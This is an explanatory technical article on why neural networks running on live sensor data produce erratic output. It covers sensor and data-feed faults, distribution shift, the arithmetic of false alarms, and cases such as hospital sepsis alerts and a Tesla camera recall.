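# Erratic output in neural networks running on live sensor data: causes, remote diagnosis and safe shutdown

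## The path from sensor to output, and the forms erratic output takes

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. The multipliers in that arithmetic are called weights, and a network can have from a few hundred to many billions of them. During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on example data, measures how far the outputs are from what the designers want, and adjusts the weights slightly. Running the trained network on new input is called inference.

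Industry and science both run inference on live sensor data. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners abroad, gives examples from critical infrastructure. Some local controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads, and models one level up search plant data for early signs of equipment problems. In particle physics, new instruments can produce hundreds of terabytes a second. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics* (Gonski, Ott et al., 2026) describes networks that sit beside the detector and select the data worth keeping.

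A neural network running on live sensor data can work well for months and then start producing erratic output within seconds. Erratic output departs from the system's normal pattern in rate, size, content or timing, whatever the cause. Runaway output is erratic output whose rate or size climbs far above normal and does not settle by itself.

### From the sensor to the effect on the world

*On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (Mhapsekar, O'Shea and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitored a rotary valve in an Irish dairy plant. An accelerometer mounted on top of the rotor housing measured acceleration about 3,422 times a second along each of three axes. Software on the sensor board cut the stream into frames of 1,024 samples, about 0.30 seconds each, and reduced the signal to a few features, including the peak acceleration and the root-mean-square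 (RMS) value, a measure of average strength. A small computer inside the plant then ran a model that classified each record as normal or anomalous. The models used were simpler than neural networks, but a neural network would take the same place in the chain.

The data feed is everything between the physical sensor and the network's input: sampling, transmission, timestamps, scaling and preprocessing. A timestamp records when a sample was taken, so a wrong clock can put readings in the wrong order. Scaling converts raw units into the range the network had in training, such as 0 to 1, so one wrong constant distorts every later reading. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) points out that even a good sensor gives a noisy approximation of the world. Sensors also have a maximum reading. The dairy plant's accelerometer could measure only up to about 4 g (four times the acceleration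 of gravity), so jolts of 5 g and 50 g would have reached the model as the same number. Between 2.3 and 7.3 per cent of records hit that limit, depending on the axis.

The network's output, like its input, consists only of numbers. In a monitoring system, this output is often an anomaly score, which triggers an alert or an action when it rises above the alarm threshold.

In a robot the network is usually a policy, meaning that it maps sensor readings to the machine's actions, and another layer of control stands between its output and the motors. Most policies that engineers train by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) output a displacement for each joint, according to *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026). Adding a reference position gives the target, q<sub>target</sub>. A motor controller then works out the turning force,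 or torque:

τ = K<sub>p</sub>(q<sub>target</sub> − q) − K<sub>d</sub>q̇

Here q is the joint's present position, q̇ is its speed, and K<sub>p</sub> and K<sub>d</sub> are constants the engineers choose. The motor pushes harder the further the joint is from its target, and the last term brakes the joint more the faster it moves. The controller runs much faster than the policy. On the bicycle robot in *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026), the policy issues 50 sets of targets a second and the joint controllers run at 8,000 cycles a second, so one bad target governs about 160 cycles of motor control before the next arrives. By then the machine has moved, so the output has already changed what the sensors measure.

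### What stays fixed after training

A network's weights usually stay fixed after training, although some systems keep learning in service. Given the same weights, input and internal memory, a network produces the same output, apart from small rounding differences and any deliberate randomness. So if a network worked in March and misbehaves in June, the first thing to suspect is a change in something other than what it learned, such as its input or internal memory.

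Erratic output can have many causes. The inputs change from moment to moment, and in some networks so does a recurrent state, a memory passed from one time step to the next. Engineers update the software around the network, the hardware ages or overheats, and the surroundings change with the season or with a new machine nearby. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, concludes that even subtle changes in the data or the operating environment can significantly affect performance.

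*A postmortem of three recent issues*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a bug that in August 2025 was sending 0.8 per cent of requests for one of the company's language models to servers with the wrong configuration. A routine change in how the company distributed its traffic then raised the share to 16 per cent in the worst hour, although nobody had retrained the model.

### A pumping station

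Consider an invented pumping station with no staff on site. An accelerometer on the pump fills one window of vibration data every second, and a network gives each window an anomaly score, which makes 86,400 scores a day. To choose the alarm threshold, the engineers run the network on windows from a pump they know to be healthy, sort the scores, and put the threshold where only one score in 10,000 lies above it. A healthy window then raises a false alarm with probability 0.0001, and the expected number of false alarms is

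86,400 × 0.0001 = 8.64 a day,

or about nine, one every two hours and 47 minutes on average.

These numbers are typical. *Spiking Neural Networks for Low-Power Vibration-Based Predictive Maintenance* (2025) describes a real network that takes three-axis vibration from an industrial pump and flags overpressure and cavitation, the formation of vapour bubbles in the liquid. *Beyond Static Thresholds* (2025), which deals with overloads in mobile-phone networks, recommends a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001 for thresholds of this type. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses 0.001 on readings ten seconds apart, which gives roughly one false alarm every three hours, almost the same as at the station.

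Starting from a tolerable false-alarm rate tells engineers what rate to expect before the system goes live. With standard methods, the relation between a threshold and its false-alarm rate typically stays unclear until then, according to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026). But the calculation assumes that future healthy windows will resemble those in the engineers' sample. Hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the surroundings all undermine that assumption, as *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes about its own thresholds for robot arms.

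Nine false alarms a day may still be too many if the operator has other stations to watch. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance for the process industries, gives a target of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator console, or 144 a day. Seventeen such stations on one console would use up that allowance with false alarms alone.

### The forms of erratic output

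Suppose every window at the station starts to score above the threshold while the pump runs exactly as before. At one alert per second, the operator receives 600 in ten minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre describes an alarm flood as more alarms than an operator can effectively manage, for instance more than ten in ten minutes, and the station passes that number in eleven seconds. In a flood, operators can miss a genuine alarm. Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, according to Process Online's *Alarming discoveries*. The article attributes the problem to control systems with too many configured alarms. A flood can therefore happen without a neural network, but a network that scores a window every second can easily produce one.

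Oscillation, or thrashing, is the form of erratic output that does the most obvious physical damage. For example, a robot arm that should hold a tray of glasses still might shake it from side to side several times a second. *Tune to Learn* (2026) describes one way this can happen. A policy reacts to noise or unfamiliar readings, the motor controller follows its commands aggressively, and the resulting movement takes the robot further from its training conditions. In the paper's experiments, having the policy issue commands less often reduced the shaking by giving the joints time to settle. Even an oscillation too small to drop the tray can cause excessive wear and shorten the life of components, according to *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026).

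A network can also get stuck on one answer. For example, a camera system above a recycling belt might label every bottle "green glass", including the brown ones. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a case recorded while testing how well a small computer running an image classifier withstood the kind of radiation found in space. In one block of 100 images, the first 61 answers were correct. The remaining 39 were all "bird", though none of the pictures contained a bird. The wrong answers arrived at the normal pace, and the system log, the power readings and a limited memory test showed nothing unusual.

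Garbled content is easier to spot. A network that writes a shift log from sensor readings might report a tank as "minus 400 per cent full" and finish the line with a string of brackets. After a faulty server configuration in August 2025, some of Anthropic's language models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

Erratic output can also take the form of unexpected silence. The pumping station, which normally sends about nine false alarms a day, sends none for a week. The program has probably stopped, the alerts are getting lost on the way, or the scores no longer come near the threshold, although the pump may be in excellent health. People probably miss this form most often because they hope to see no alerts.

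### Why the form rarely identifies the cause

The same cause can produce different kinds of erratic output in different networks. One such cause is distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data now arriving. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) shows that on inputs far from the training data, some networks produce outputs that grow without limit, while others settle on a constant. At the pumping station, the same unfamiliar vibration could therefore cause repeated alarms with one network design and a constant score that looks normal with another.

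Different faults can also produce the same erratic output. A classifier would repeat itself if the camera image froze, if memory were corrupted, or if an input far from the training data pushed the network towards its constant output. Memon and colleagues declined to name the part that had failed, even though they had the board in front of them. All nine of their failures began under a wide beam that covered the memory chip as well as the processor, which might suggest a memory fault. But they had run the wide beam after the narrow one, on a board that had already absorbed radiation, so they could not separate the effect of the beam's width from that of order and dose.

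Faults can also overlap. In August 2025, Anthropic had three separate bugs at once, each with different symptoms on different hardware, and users' reports looked like random deterioration. The form of the erratic output is weak evidence of where the fault is, but it is still worth noting because an operator can use it to judge how urgent the problem is and what might get hurt.

### Why a network is harder to debug than a rule

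Mhapsekar and colleagues labelled a vibration record as anomalous if its combined RMS value was 0.5 mm/s or less, because a running rotor vibrates continuously and a weaker signal departs from that. An engineer puzzled by the rule's alarms can read it and see that it marks 44.9 per cent of the records as anomalous because the threshold is just below the median of the data (0.508). Changing the threshold has a predictable effect. A neural network trained to reproduce the same labels would have no explicit threshold. Its boundary between normal and anomalous records would depend on all its weights together, and altering one weight to correct one mistake could change the outputs for many other inputs.

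A hand-written program, if its author was careful, tends to halt with an error message on unforeseen input. A neural network performs the same arithmetic on unfamiliar input as on familiar input, and that arithmetic works on almost any numbers as long as there are the right number of them. The network therefore "does not fail to answer", in the words of Rocha and colleagues. Researchers have methods for attaching a measure of confidence to each output, but most models in practical use cannot signal "I don't know", as Valdenegro-Toro notes.

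In *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) interviewed people who maintain networks and found that existing tools often do not fully explain the underlying cause of unexpected behaviour. This is thin evidence about industry because they had held only four interviews, all with academic researchers, but CISA also lists longer recovery times among the effects of opaque models. The interviewees said that many failures came from badly formatted input and not from the model itself, which is a reason to check the data feed before trying to interpret any weights.

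### What "stopping" can mean

An operator can stop erratic output in ways that have very different effects. Pausing the output blocks alerts and commands, but the network keeps running and engineers can keep recording what it does. Stopping the program ends inference altogether and usually wipes the recurrent state, which may have held evidence of what went wrong. Neither action necessarily stops the machine. If a robot's policy stops sending commands, its joint controllers may keep driving towards the last target unless the designers have arranged something else.

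Stopping the whole machine is a separate physical act with its own hazards. A balancing robot falls over when its motors lose power. At the pumping station, muting the alerts or ending the program leaves the pump running unmonitored, and switching off the pump lets the water rise behind it.

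## Faults in sensors and data feeds

A broken sensor can stop sending data or keep sending wrong numbers. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home devices, calls these fail-stop and non-fail-stop faults, and lists outliers, spikes, stuck values, heavy noise and drift as the most common non-fail-stop faults. Engineers try to catch wrong numbers by running simple checks on the data before it reaches the network.

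Ocean scientists, who cannot easily visit their buoys, have standardised such checks. A manual from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, requires tests that readings are physically possible (a range test) and plausible for the season (a climatology test). It strongly recommends tests for spikes, rapid change and flat lines. The ocean-observing network GCOOS attaches an eight-digit code to its data, with one digit per test, the first for gaps in time. Engineers can also compare sensors that should agree.

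Suppose the network at the pumping station also receives the pump room's temperature as an input. In the training data this averaged 20 °C, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5 °C. The preprocessing subtracts 20 from each reading and divides the result by 5, so 25 °C reaches the network as 1.

### Drift, offset and gain

Drift is an error that grows slowly. If the room thermometer gains 0.01 °C a day, it reads 3.65 °C too high after a year, and the network's input is 0.73 too high. The anomaly scores may gradually rise until false alarms become frequent, or fall until real faults no longer reach the threshold. A change of 0.01 °C a day is far too small for a range or rate-of-change check to catch, but comparison with a second thermometer will reveal the error unless both drift the same way. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* describes drifts that, according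 to developers, took two to three years to show.

An offset is an error of constant size. If a technician replaces a thermometer with one that reads 3 °C high, for example, the output shifts at that moment and stays shifted. A rate-of-change check can catch the step if it is large enough, but the readings afterwards are as smooth as before, and only a second sensor will show that they are wrong. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites aerospace research with offsets from 1.2 to 60 per cent of the nominal value.

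A changed gain multiplies every reading by the same factor, between 0.3 and 0.7 in the aerospace research. If bearing wear doubles the pump's vibration while the accelerometer loses half its sensitivity, the two changes cancel out and the network classifies the pump as healthy. The readings stay in range and keep varying. ODWGtools' *real time quality control*, the documentation for a software package that checks sensor readings, describes an attenuation test for signals that vary less than they should.

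### Stuck values, dropouts and spikes

A stuck sensor repeats one reading for longer than expected. That reading can lie inside the normal range, so a range check may pass it. If the network depends mostly on the stuck sensor, its output may freeze too. If it combines several sensors, the frozen reading gradually stops matching the others. In a network that monitors a pump, for example, the anomaly score can then rise although the pump is fine. A check for repeated values exposes the fault, but engineers have to decide how many repeats are too many, because some working sensors also repeat themselves. A thermometer that rounds to whole degrees can correctly give the same reading for hours.

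In a dropout, readings stop arriving, and what the network receives depends on the software between it and the sensor. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), a paper about systems at Meta, describes how a broken logging mechanism can turn values into blanks or −1 until someone repairs it. At the station, −1 would be mistaken for a real reading from a freezing room and reach the network as −4.2. The simplest check is whether a new reading has arrived in the last few seconds.

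A spike lasts for about one reading. The network's output often jumps and then recovers, which produces one false alarm. But preprocessing can spread the effect. In a window of 1,024 vibration samples with an RMS value of 1, replacing one sample with a spike of 50 raises the RMS value to about 1.85. A spike test compares each raw reading with its neighbours, so it has to run before the software computes the RMS value.

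### Blocked lenses

Mud on a camera lens hides objects without interrupting the data feed. The images still arrive on time with the right number of pixels, but the network may report an empty scene. Engineers can detect the mud by comparing cameras whose views overlap, or by training a second network to recognise a blocked lens.

*Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection*, a Tesla recall notice, describes cars in which the neural network that detects blocked cameras did not always check every camera. From software release 2023.32.4, cars with Tesla's version 4.0 computer ran the network on the B-pillar camera, in the post between the front and rear doors, only when the driver had turned on Full Self-Driving (FSD). With FSD off, a driver using the simpler Autosteer functions could get no warning that this camera was blocked. UN rules require the car to give a warning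 and refuse lane changes in that condition. Tesla argued that the fault created no unreasonable risk because other cameras have overlapping views, and corrected it in release 2024.26.7. Operators need to confirm that their checks are running, because a blindness detector produces no alert both when the lens is clean and when the detector is off.

A detector can also miss a problem while it is running. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating nine crashes of Teslas using FSD, one of them fatal, in poor visibility such as glare or airborne dust. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system either did not detect the conditions or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine. The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla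 in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) how long the system takes to recognise reduced visibility and warn the driver.

### Wrong times and swapped channels

Because a late reading describes an earlier state of the machine, alarms come late and a policy may correct an error that no longer exists. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) explains that inputs computed over a time window are the first to become too old, because most of their age comes from the length of the window. Engineers can find late data by subtracting each reading's timestamp from the current time, as long as the clocks that supply the two times are right.

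Software that assumes the wrong sampling rate can misread a signal's frequency even when every value is correct. For example, if an accelerometer takes 3,000 samples a second but the software assumes 3,422, the rate at the Irish dairy plant, a vibration of 50 cycles a second appears as 57. The network may then report a pump fault that does not exist. Range and repeated-value checks miss this error, but it can be detected by counting the samples that arrive in a minute.

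Genuine readings can also appear out of sequence. *Self-verifying time-resolved multicomponent gas analysis from raw sensor signals* (2026) tested a gas-sensing network by replacing 20 seconds of one recording with the same 20 seconds of the next. Every sample was a real measurement, and the data were physically inconsistent only at the two joins. A rate-of-change check would catch such a join only if the values on either side differed sharply.

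Swapped channels are a familiar problem in medicine, for example in electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the body. *Simulating Arbitrary Electrode Reversals in Standard 12-Lead ECG* cites reversal rates for the limb electrodes of 0.8 per cent in standard recordings and 7.5 per cent in portable monitors. Swapping the two arm electrodes turns part of the trace upside down, which can suggest a heart attack. In *A Study of the Frequency of Lead Reversal*, the ECG machine's automatic reading detected none of the misplaced electrodes that human reviewers agreed on.

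A network that expects its inputs in a fixed order is vulnerable to anything that changes that order, such as a swapped cable or a software update that rearranges columns. If the swapped sensors have similar ranges, a range check will miss the error, but a check on how the channels relate to each other can reveal it. A technician can also warm one thermometer by hand and see which channel responds.

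### From Celsius to Fahrenheit

Now suppose that a software update at the pumping station switches the temperature feed from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The room is still at 20 °C, but the feed delivers 68. The scaled input was

(20 − 20) / 5 = 0

and becomes

(68 − 20) / 5 = 9.6.

The network receives a room temperature reading 9.6 standard deviations above average. Its first layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With a weight of 0.3, temperature used to contribute between −0.6 and 0.6 on most days, and now it contributes 2.88. That can outweigh the vibration readings, although networks differ in how they extrapolate from such an extreme input.

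If a software update switches a thermometer's feed from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a room at 20 °C is suddenly reported as 68. A rate-of-change check would catch a jump of 48 degrees in one second, but if the update also restarts the program, there may be no earlier reading to compare with. A range check works only if engineers choose the limits for the room. An electronic thermometer may be able to measure up to 85 °C, but an upper limit of 85 would let the 68 through, while a limit of 45 would stop it. Even the lower limit fails in cold weather. At 0 °C the feed delivers 32, a plausible Celsius reading for a hot day, and the readings stay below 45 until the room warms to about 7 °C. An update installed in January could therefore trigger no alarm until March. A second thermometer that still reports in Celsius would expose the error in any season.

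### How preprocessing hides faults

A network cannot compute with a missing value, so the preprocessing has to fill the gap. Filling it with the last reading turns a dropout into a stuck value. If the vibration feed fails while the pump is healthy, the network keeps receiving healthy vibration readings even if the pump later develops a fault. Filling the gap with the training average makes the scaled input exactly 0, which is a typical value. The fill-in value can also be wrong. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, describes one engineer who had found a corrupted fill-in value.

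Clipping, which cuts extreme inputs down to a fixed limit, can hide the Fahrenheit error. If the preprocessing limits scaled inputs to between −3 and 3, the network receives a constant 3 whenever the room is warmer than about 2 °C, and responds as if the room were at 35 °C. Clipping may well prevent many alarms, but it also removes the clearest sign that something is wrong.

Checks for missing and extreme values should run on the raw readings, before any filling or clipping. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that in five of seven sessions with teams that run such systems, the teams tracked statistics such as the minimum, the maximum and the number of blanks later, on the formatted inputs at the moment of inference. Checks at that stage can catch a failed data request or a mismatched format, but if the software has already filled the gaps, the number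 of blanks will be zero.

Checks also fail when people ignore them. Meta encouraged its engineers to set an alert for any input whose share of non-blank values dropped by more than 30 per cent. Shankar and colleagues report that the alert gave so many false alarms that engineers silenced it. One difficulty is that many inputs have little effect on the predictions, which can stay about as accurate as before even when one of those inputs turns into garbage.

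### Experiments with injected faults

Windmann and colleagues measured how much sensor faults reduce the accuracy of forecasting models, using real data on Beijing's air, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and motorway traffic. Each model received 96 hours of readings and predicted the next 6 or 96 hours. The researchers injected eight faults, one at a time, with a severity drawn at random up to a fixed maximum. Most of the faults affected no more than half of the channels. The researchers divided the mean squared error with the fault by the error without it.

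The damage depended heavily on the task. When six trained models predicted only the transformer's oil temperature, six hours ahead, the worst fault for each model multiplied its squared error by 5.6 to 6.2, which makes a typical error in degrees about 2.4 times as large. At 96 hours ahead, the factor was only 1.4 to 1.8. But the six-hour forecasts were very accurate without the fault, and even with it they had smaller errors than the 96-hour ones. When the models predicted all seven of the transformer's channels, the factor stayed below 1.5.

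These faults were mild compared with the one at the pumping station. The largest lasting offset in the experiment was 0.75 standard deviations and the largest spike was 7.5, while the Fahrenheit feed continuously adds 9.6 on a normal day. The experiment also measured only the size of the errors, so operators cannot use it to estimate how often a fault would cause an alarm flood.

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder by placing each fault in a part of the input that was especially important for the prediction. It tested 21 models on six datasets. Models that were more accurate on clean data tended to be affected more by the faults, and the model with the second-lowest error on clean data became the worst of all. Every catastrophic failure came from faults that changed the process generating the data, rather than from passing errors in the readings.

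Windmann and colleagues found a less regular pattern. The same model had the lowest error on the Beijing data both with and without faults, but on the traffic data, the most accurate model on clean input was among those that deteriorated most. They also tried several training methods meant to make models more robust, but none helped in every case. Training on disturbed inputs made models less sensitive to faults on the air and turbine data but more sensitive on the traffic data. Engineers therefore probably have to test their own network by injecting faults, ideally ones recorded at their own site.

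### More alerts from valid data

A data feed with no fault can still change a network's output. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, warns that valid data do not guarantee stable behaviour. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, give an example from two German hospitals. They trained networks on older patient records to predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), delirium and acute kidney injury, then ran them on records from later years.

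At the first hospital, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.86 per cent in 2018 to 17.17 per cent in 2021, while the share who had sepsis barely changed, from 1.67 per cent to 1.66 per cent. Even if every patient with sepsis triggered an alert, about 86 per cent of the patients with alerts in 2018 did not have sepsis, and about 90 per cent in 2021. At the second hospital, the alert rate stayed close to 12.8 per cent from 2019 to 2021.

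The networks' AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a condition gets a higher score than one without it, hardly changed at either hospital. For sepsis at the first hospital it fell from 96.3 to 95.6 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked, so if every patient's score rises by the same amount, it stays the same while more scores cross the alarm threshold. An operator who watches only the AUROC can therefore miss a large rise in alerts.

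The researchers think the extra alerts probably came from the growing number of observations in each patient's record. This can't be the whole explanation, because records also grew at the second hospital, where alerts stayed level. The researchers also replayed old records instead of following a live system. Still, their results show why operators should track the number of readings per patient or machine as well as the values.

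### How many failures begin in the data feed

Existing surveys of failures do not give a clear figure for the share caused by bad data. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined outages in one of Google's largest machine-learning systems and found that most had little to do with machine learning itself. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) reports that 30 per cent of the failures in that work were inherent to machine learning and 40 per cent to distributed systems, in which many computers work together. Neither figure separates bad data from other causes.

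Surveys classify failures differently, so they count different things. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) has categories for infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine and operations, but none for the data feed. In *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), problems with model performance make up 38 per cent of the issues practitioners reported, and their causes include both wrong data formats and real changes in the world. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) has a narrower category for cases where one component passes another the wrong type of data, such as text in place of a number. These made up eight (5.3 per cent) of 150 incidents in systems with several AI components. Most of those systems worked with documents and software tools, so the share could be quite different for sensors.

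Surveys also miss failures that nobody notices. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classes 19 of 36 publicly documented AI incidents as silent, a count that excludes any failures never discovered. In *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a practitioner recalls a changed database query that did not stop the system but could have caused damage of "close to millions of euros". Even a complete list of incidents would not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many systems are running without trouble, as *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) points out. An operator who wants to know how often a data feed fails has to keep a log of its faults.

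## Distribution shift: inputs unlike the training data

A network can produce erratic output even when all the sensors work, because the conditions they measure have changed since training. For example, if engineers at a pumping station collect all their training data in summer, the network won't receive readings from a cold room until months later.

### Kinds of shift

Let x be a network's input and y the correct answer. At the pumping station, x is a window of vibration data and the room temperature, and y is either "healthy" or "faulty". p(x) is how often each input occurs, p(y) is how often each answer is the correct one, and p(y|x) is the probability that an answer is correct given a particular input.

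In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the relationship between inputs and correct outputs, p(y|x), stays the same. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition for its experiments. For example, the pump room might cool to 5 °C in January, three standard deviations below the training average. The same combination of vibration and temperature still indicates the same pump condition, but the network had few or no cold examples to learn from, so its answers there may be poor.

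In label shift, p(y) changes while healthy and faulty pumps each produce the same kind of data as before. Suppose the network flags 90 per cent of faulty windows and 0.01 per cent of healthy ones, and one window in 10,000 is faulty. In a million windows, the 100 faulty ones cause 90 alerts and the healthy ones cause about 100, so 47 per cent of the alerts are genuine. If the water company then installs a new pump and only one window in 100,000 is faulty, a million windows produce nine genuine alerts and still about 100 false ones. The genuine share falls to 8 per cent, even though the network responds to each window as before.

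In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. For example, a neighbour might install a compressor that shakes the floor at the frequency that used to indicate a worn bearing. A window of readings that once indicated a fault now often comes from a healthy pump. The compressor also makes strong vibration more common, which changes p(x), and real shifts are often mixed in this way. But the correct answer can also change while the inputs stay the same. If the company decides to replace bearings earlier, a degree of wear that used to count as healthy now counts as faulty, and no check on the sensor readings will reveal the change.

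### Why a small shift can cause a flood

The engineers at the station set the alarm threshold so that one healthy window in 10,000 exceeds it. If the scores of healthy windows follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the threshold is 3.72.

Now the surroundings change slightly and every healthy score rises by 1. A window raises a false alarm if its old score would have been above 2.72, which has a probability of 0.003274. The expected number of false alarms becomes

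86,400 × 0.003274 ≈ 283 a day,

or one every five minutes, compared with about nine a day before. Yet a single score would rarely look odd. About 98 per cent of the new scores are below 3, a value that healthy windows already exceeded 117 times a day before the shift.

| Change in the healthy scores | Probability of a false alarm per window | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 9 |
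| Mean falls by 1 | 0.0000012 | 0.1 |
| Mean rises by 0.5 | 0.00064 | 56 |
| Mean rises by 1 | 0.0033 | 283 |
| Mean rises by 2 | 0.043 | 3,700 |
| Spread doubles, mean unchanged | 0.031 | 2,700 |

False alarms rise so fast because the bell curve is very thin at the threshold and thickens quickly towards the middle. A stricter threshold makes the relative increase larger. If one healthy window in 100 exceeds the threshold, a rise of one standard deviation multiplies the false alarms by nine. At one in 10,000 the factor is 33, and at one in a million it is 87. Setting a very strict threshold to limit false alarms therefore makes their rate more sensitive to small changes.

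Doubling the spread of the scores causes about 2,700 false alarms a day without changing the average, so an operator who tracks only the average would see nothing wrong. If the average falls, the station sends only one false alarm in ten days. This looks like an improvement, but the scores of faulty windows may have fallen too, so that some genuine faults no longer reach the threshold.

The IChemE Safety Centre gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood. A rate of 2,700 a day exceeds this, averaging 19 in ten minutes, while 283 a day averages only two. But a change in the weather affects many sites at once. If one operator watches 17 such stations and a cold spell raises all their scores by one standard deviation, about 33 false alarms arrive every ten minutes.

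Real scores do not follow the bell curve exactly, and the false alarm rate depends on the extreme scores. If the probability of a high score falls exponentially, more slowly than in the bell curve, a rise of one standard deviation increases the station's false alarms from nine a day to only 23. Engineers can estimate the effect for their own system by adding a small amount to recorded healthy scores and counting how many cross the threshold.

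### Sepsis alerts at the start of COVID-19

US hospitals went through a large shift in the spring of 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. They compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case, using the same alarm threshold throughout and counting at most one alert per patient per day.

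Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent, the number of patients fell by 35 per cent, and the number of alerts rose by 43 per cent. These figures fit together because the number of alerts is the number of patients times the share with an alert. Before rounding, the share grew by a factor of 2.19 and the number of patients by a factor of 0.653:

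2.19 × 0.653 = 1.43.

Part of the change came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average. Losing healthier patients can raise the share of patients with alerts, but it cannot add alerts. Even if the hospitals had lost only patients without an alert, the 953 alerts would have come from 14 per cent of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from higher scores.

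The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses said there were too many. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time.

These counts do not show whether the extra alerts were wrong, because the researchers did not measure the model's accuracy. Many of the new patients were dangerously ill. More than a quarter of people in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died, according to earlier research that Wong and colleagues cite. All three kinds of shift could have been present, because the mix of patients had changed, dangerous illness had probably become more common, and the same vital signs may have meant something different. Even a correct alert might have led to the wrong response, since hospitals had designed many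 of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a review, says that a widely used sepsis system had to be turned off because it could not adapt to changing patient demographics, but the counts from the 24 hospitals do not establish that.

The version of the sepsis model that Epic released in 2018 was a penalised logistic regression, not a neural network, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) also calls it a penalised regression. Such a model multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The hospitals' experience therefore doesn't show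 how a neural network's internal layers respond to unfamiliar patients. It is still relevant to neural networks, because any system that compares a score with a fixed threshold can send more alerts when the scores rise.

Epic's 2022 version uses decision trees, so it is not a neural network either. The 2026 validation found that the score needed to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, although each had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. At those thresholds, 13 to 26 per cent of patients with alerts had sepsis. A threshold copied from one site to another could therefore produce far too many alerts or miss many cases on its first day.

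Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) tested neural networks on slower changes in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*. They trained the networks on the records of intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on patients from 2017 to 2019. Of four prediction tasks, performance fell most on sepsis. The researchers illustrated the drop with a group of 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, and an alert for anyone whose predicted risk is above 10 per cent. The network would catch seven of the 11 and raise 25 false alarms if the patients came from its own period, but catch six and raise 32 false alarms if they came from the later one.

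Training on all the records from 2008 to 2016 reduced the false alarms on the later patients to 29 and the missed cases from five to three. Guo and colleagues also tried several training methods meant to make networks robust to such shifts. These did no better than ordinary training on the same years, so the newer data seem to have helped more than the special methods did.

### How a ReLU network continues beyond its data

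In these examples, most of the new inputs still resembled some of the training data. When an input lies far outside that data, the output depends on how the network's learned function happens to extrapolate.

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0, so its output is max(0, z). For any particular input, some units are on and the others give 0. As long as the same units stay on, the whole network reduces to one linear formula,

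output = Vx + a,

where V and a are fixed numbers. When the input changes enough to turn a unit on or off, V and a change too. With a single input, the graph of the output is a chain of straight segments, and mathematicians call such a function piecewise linear.

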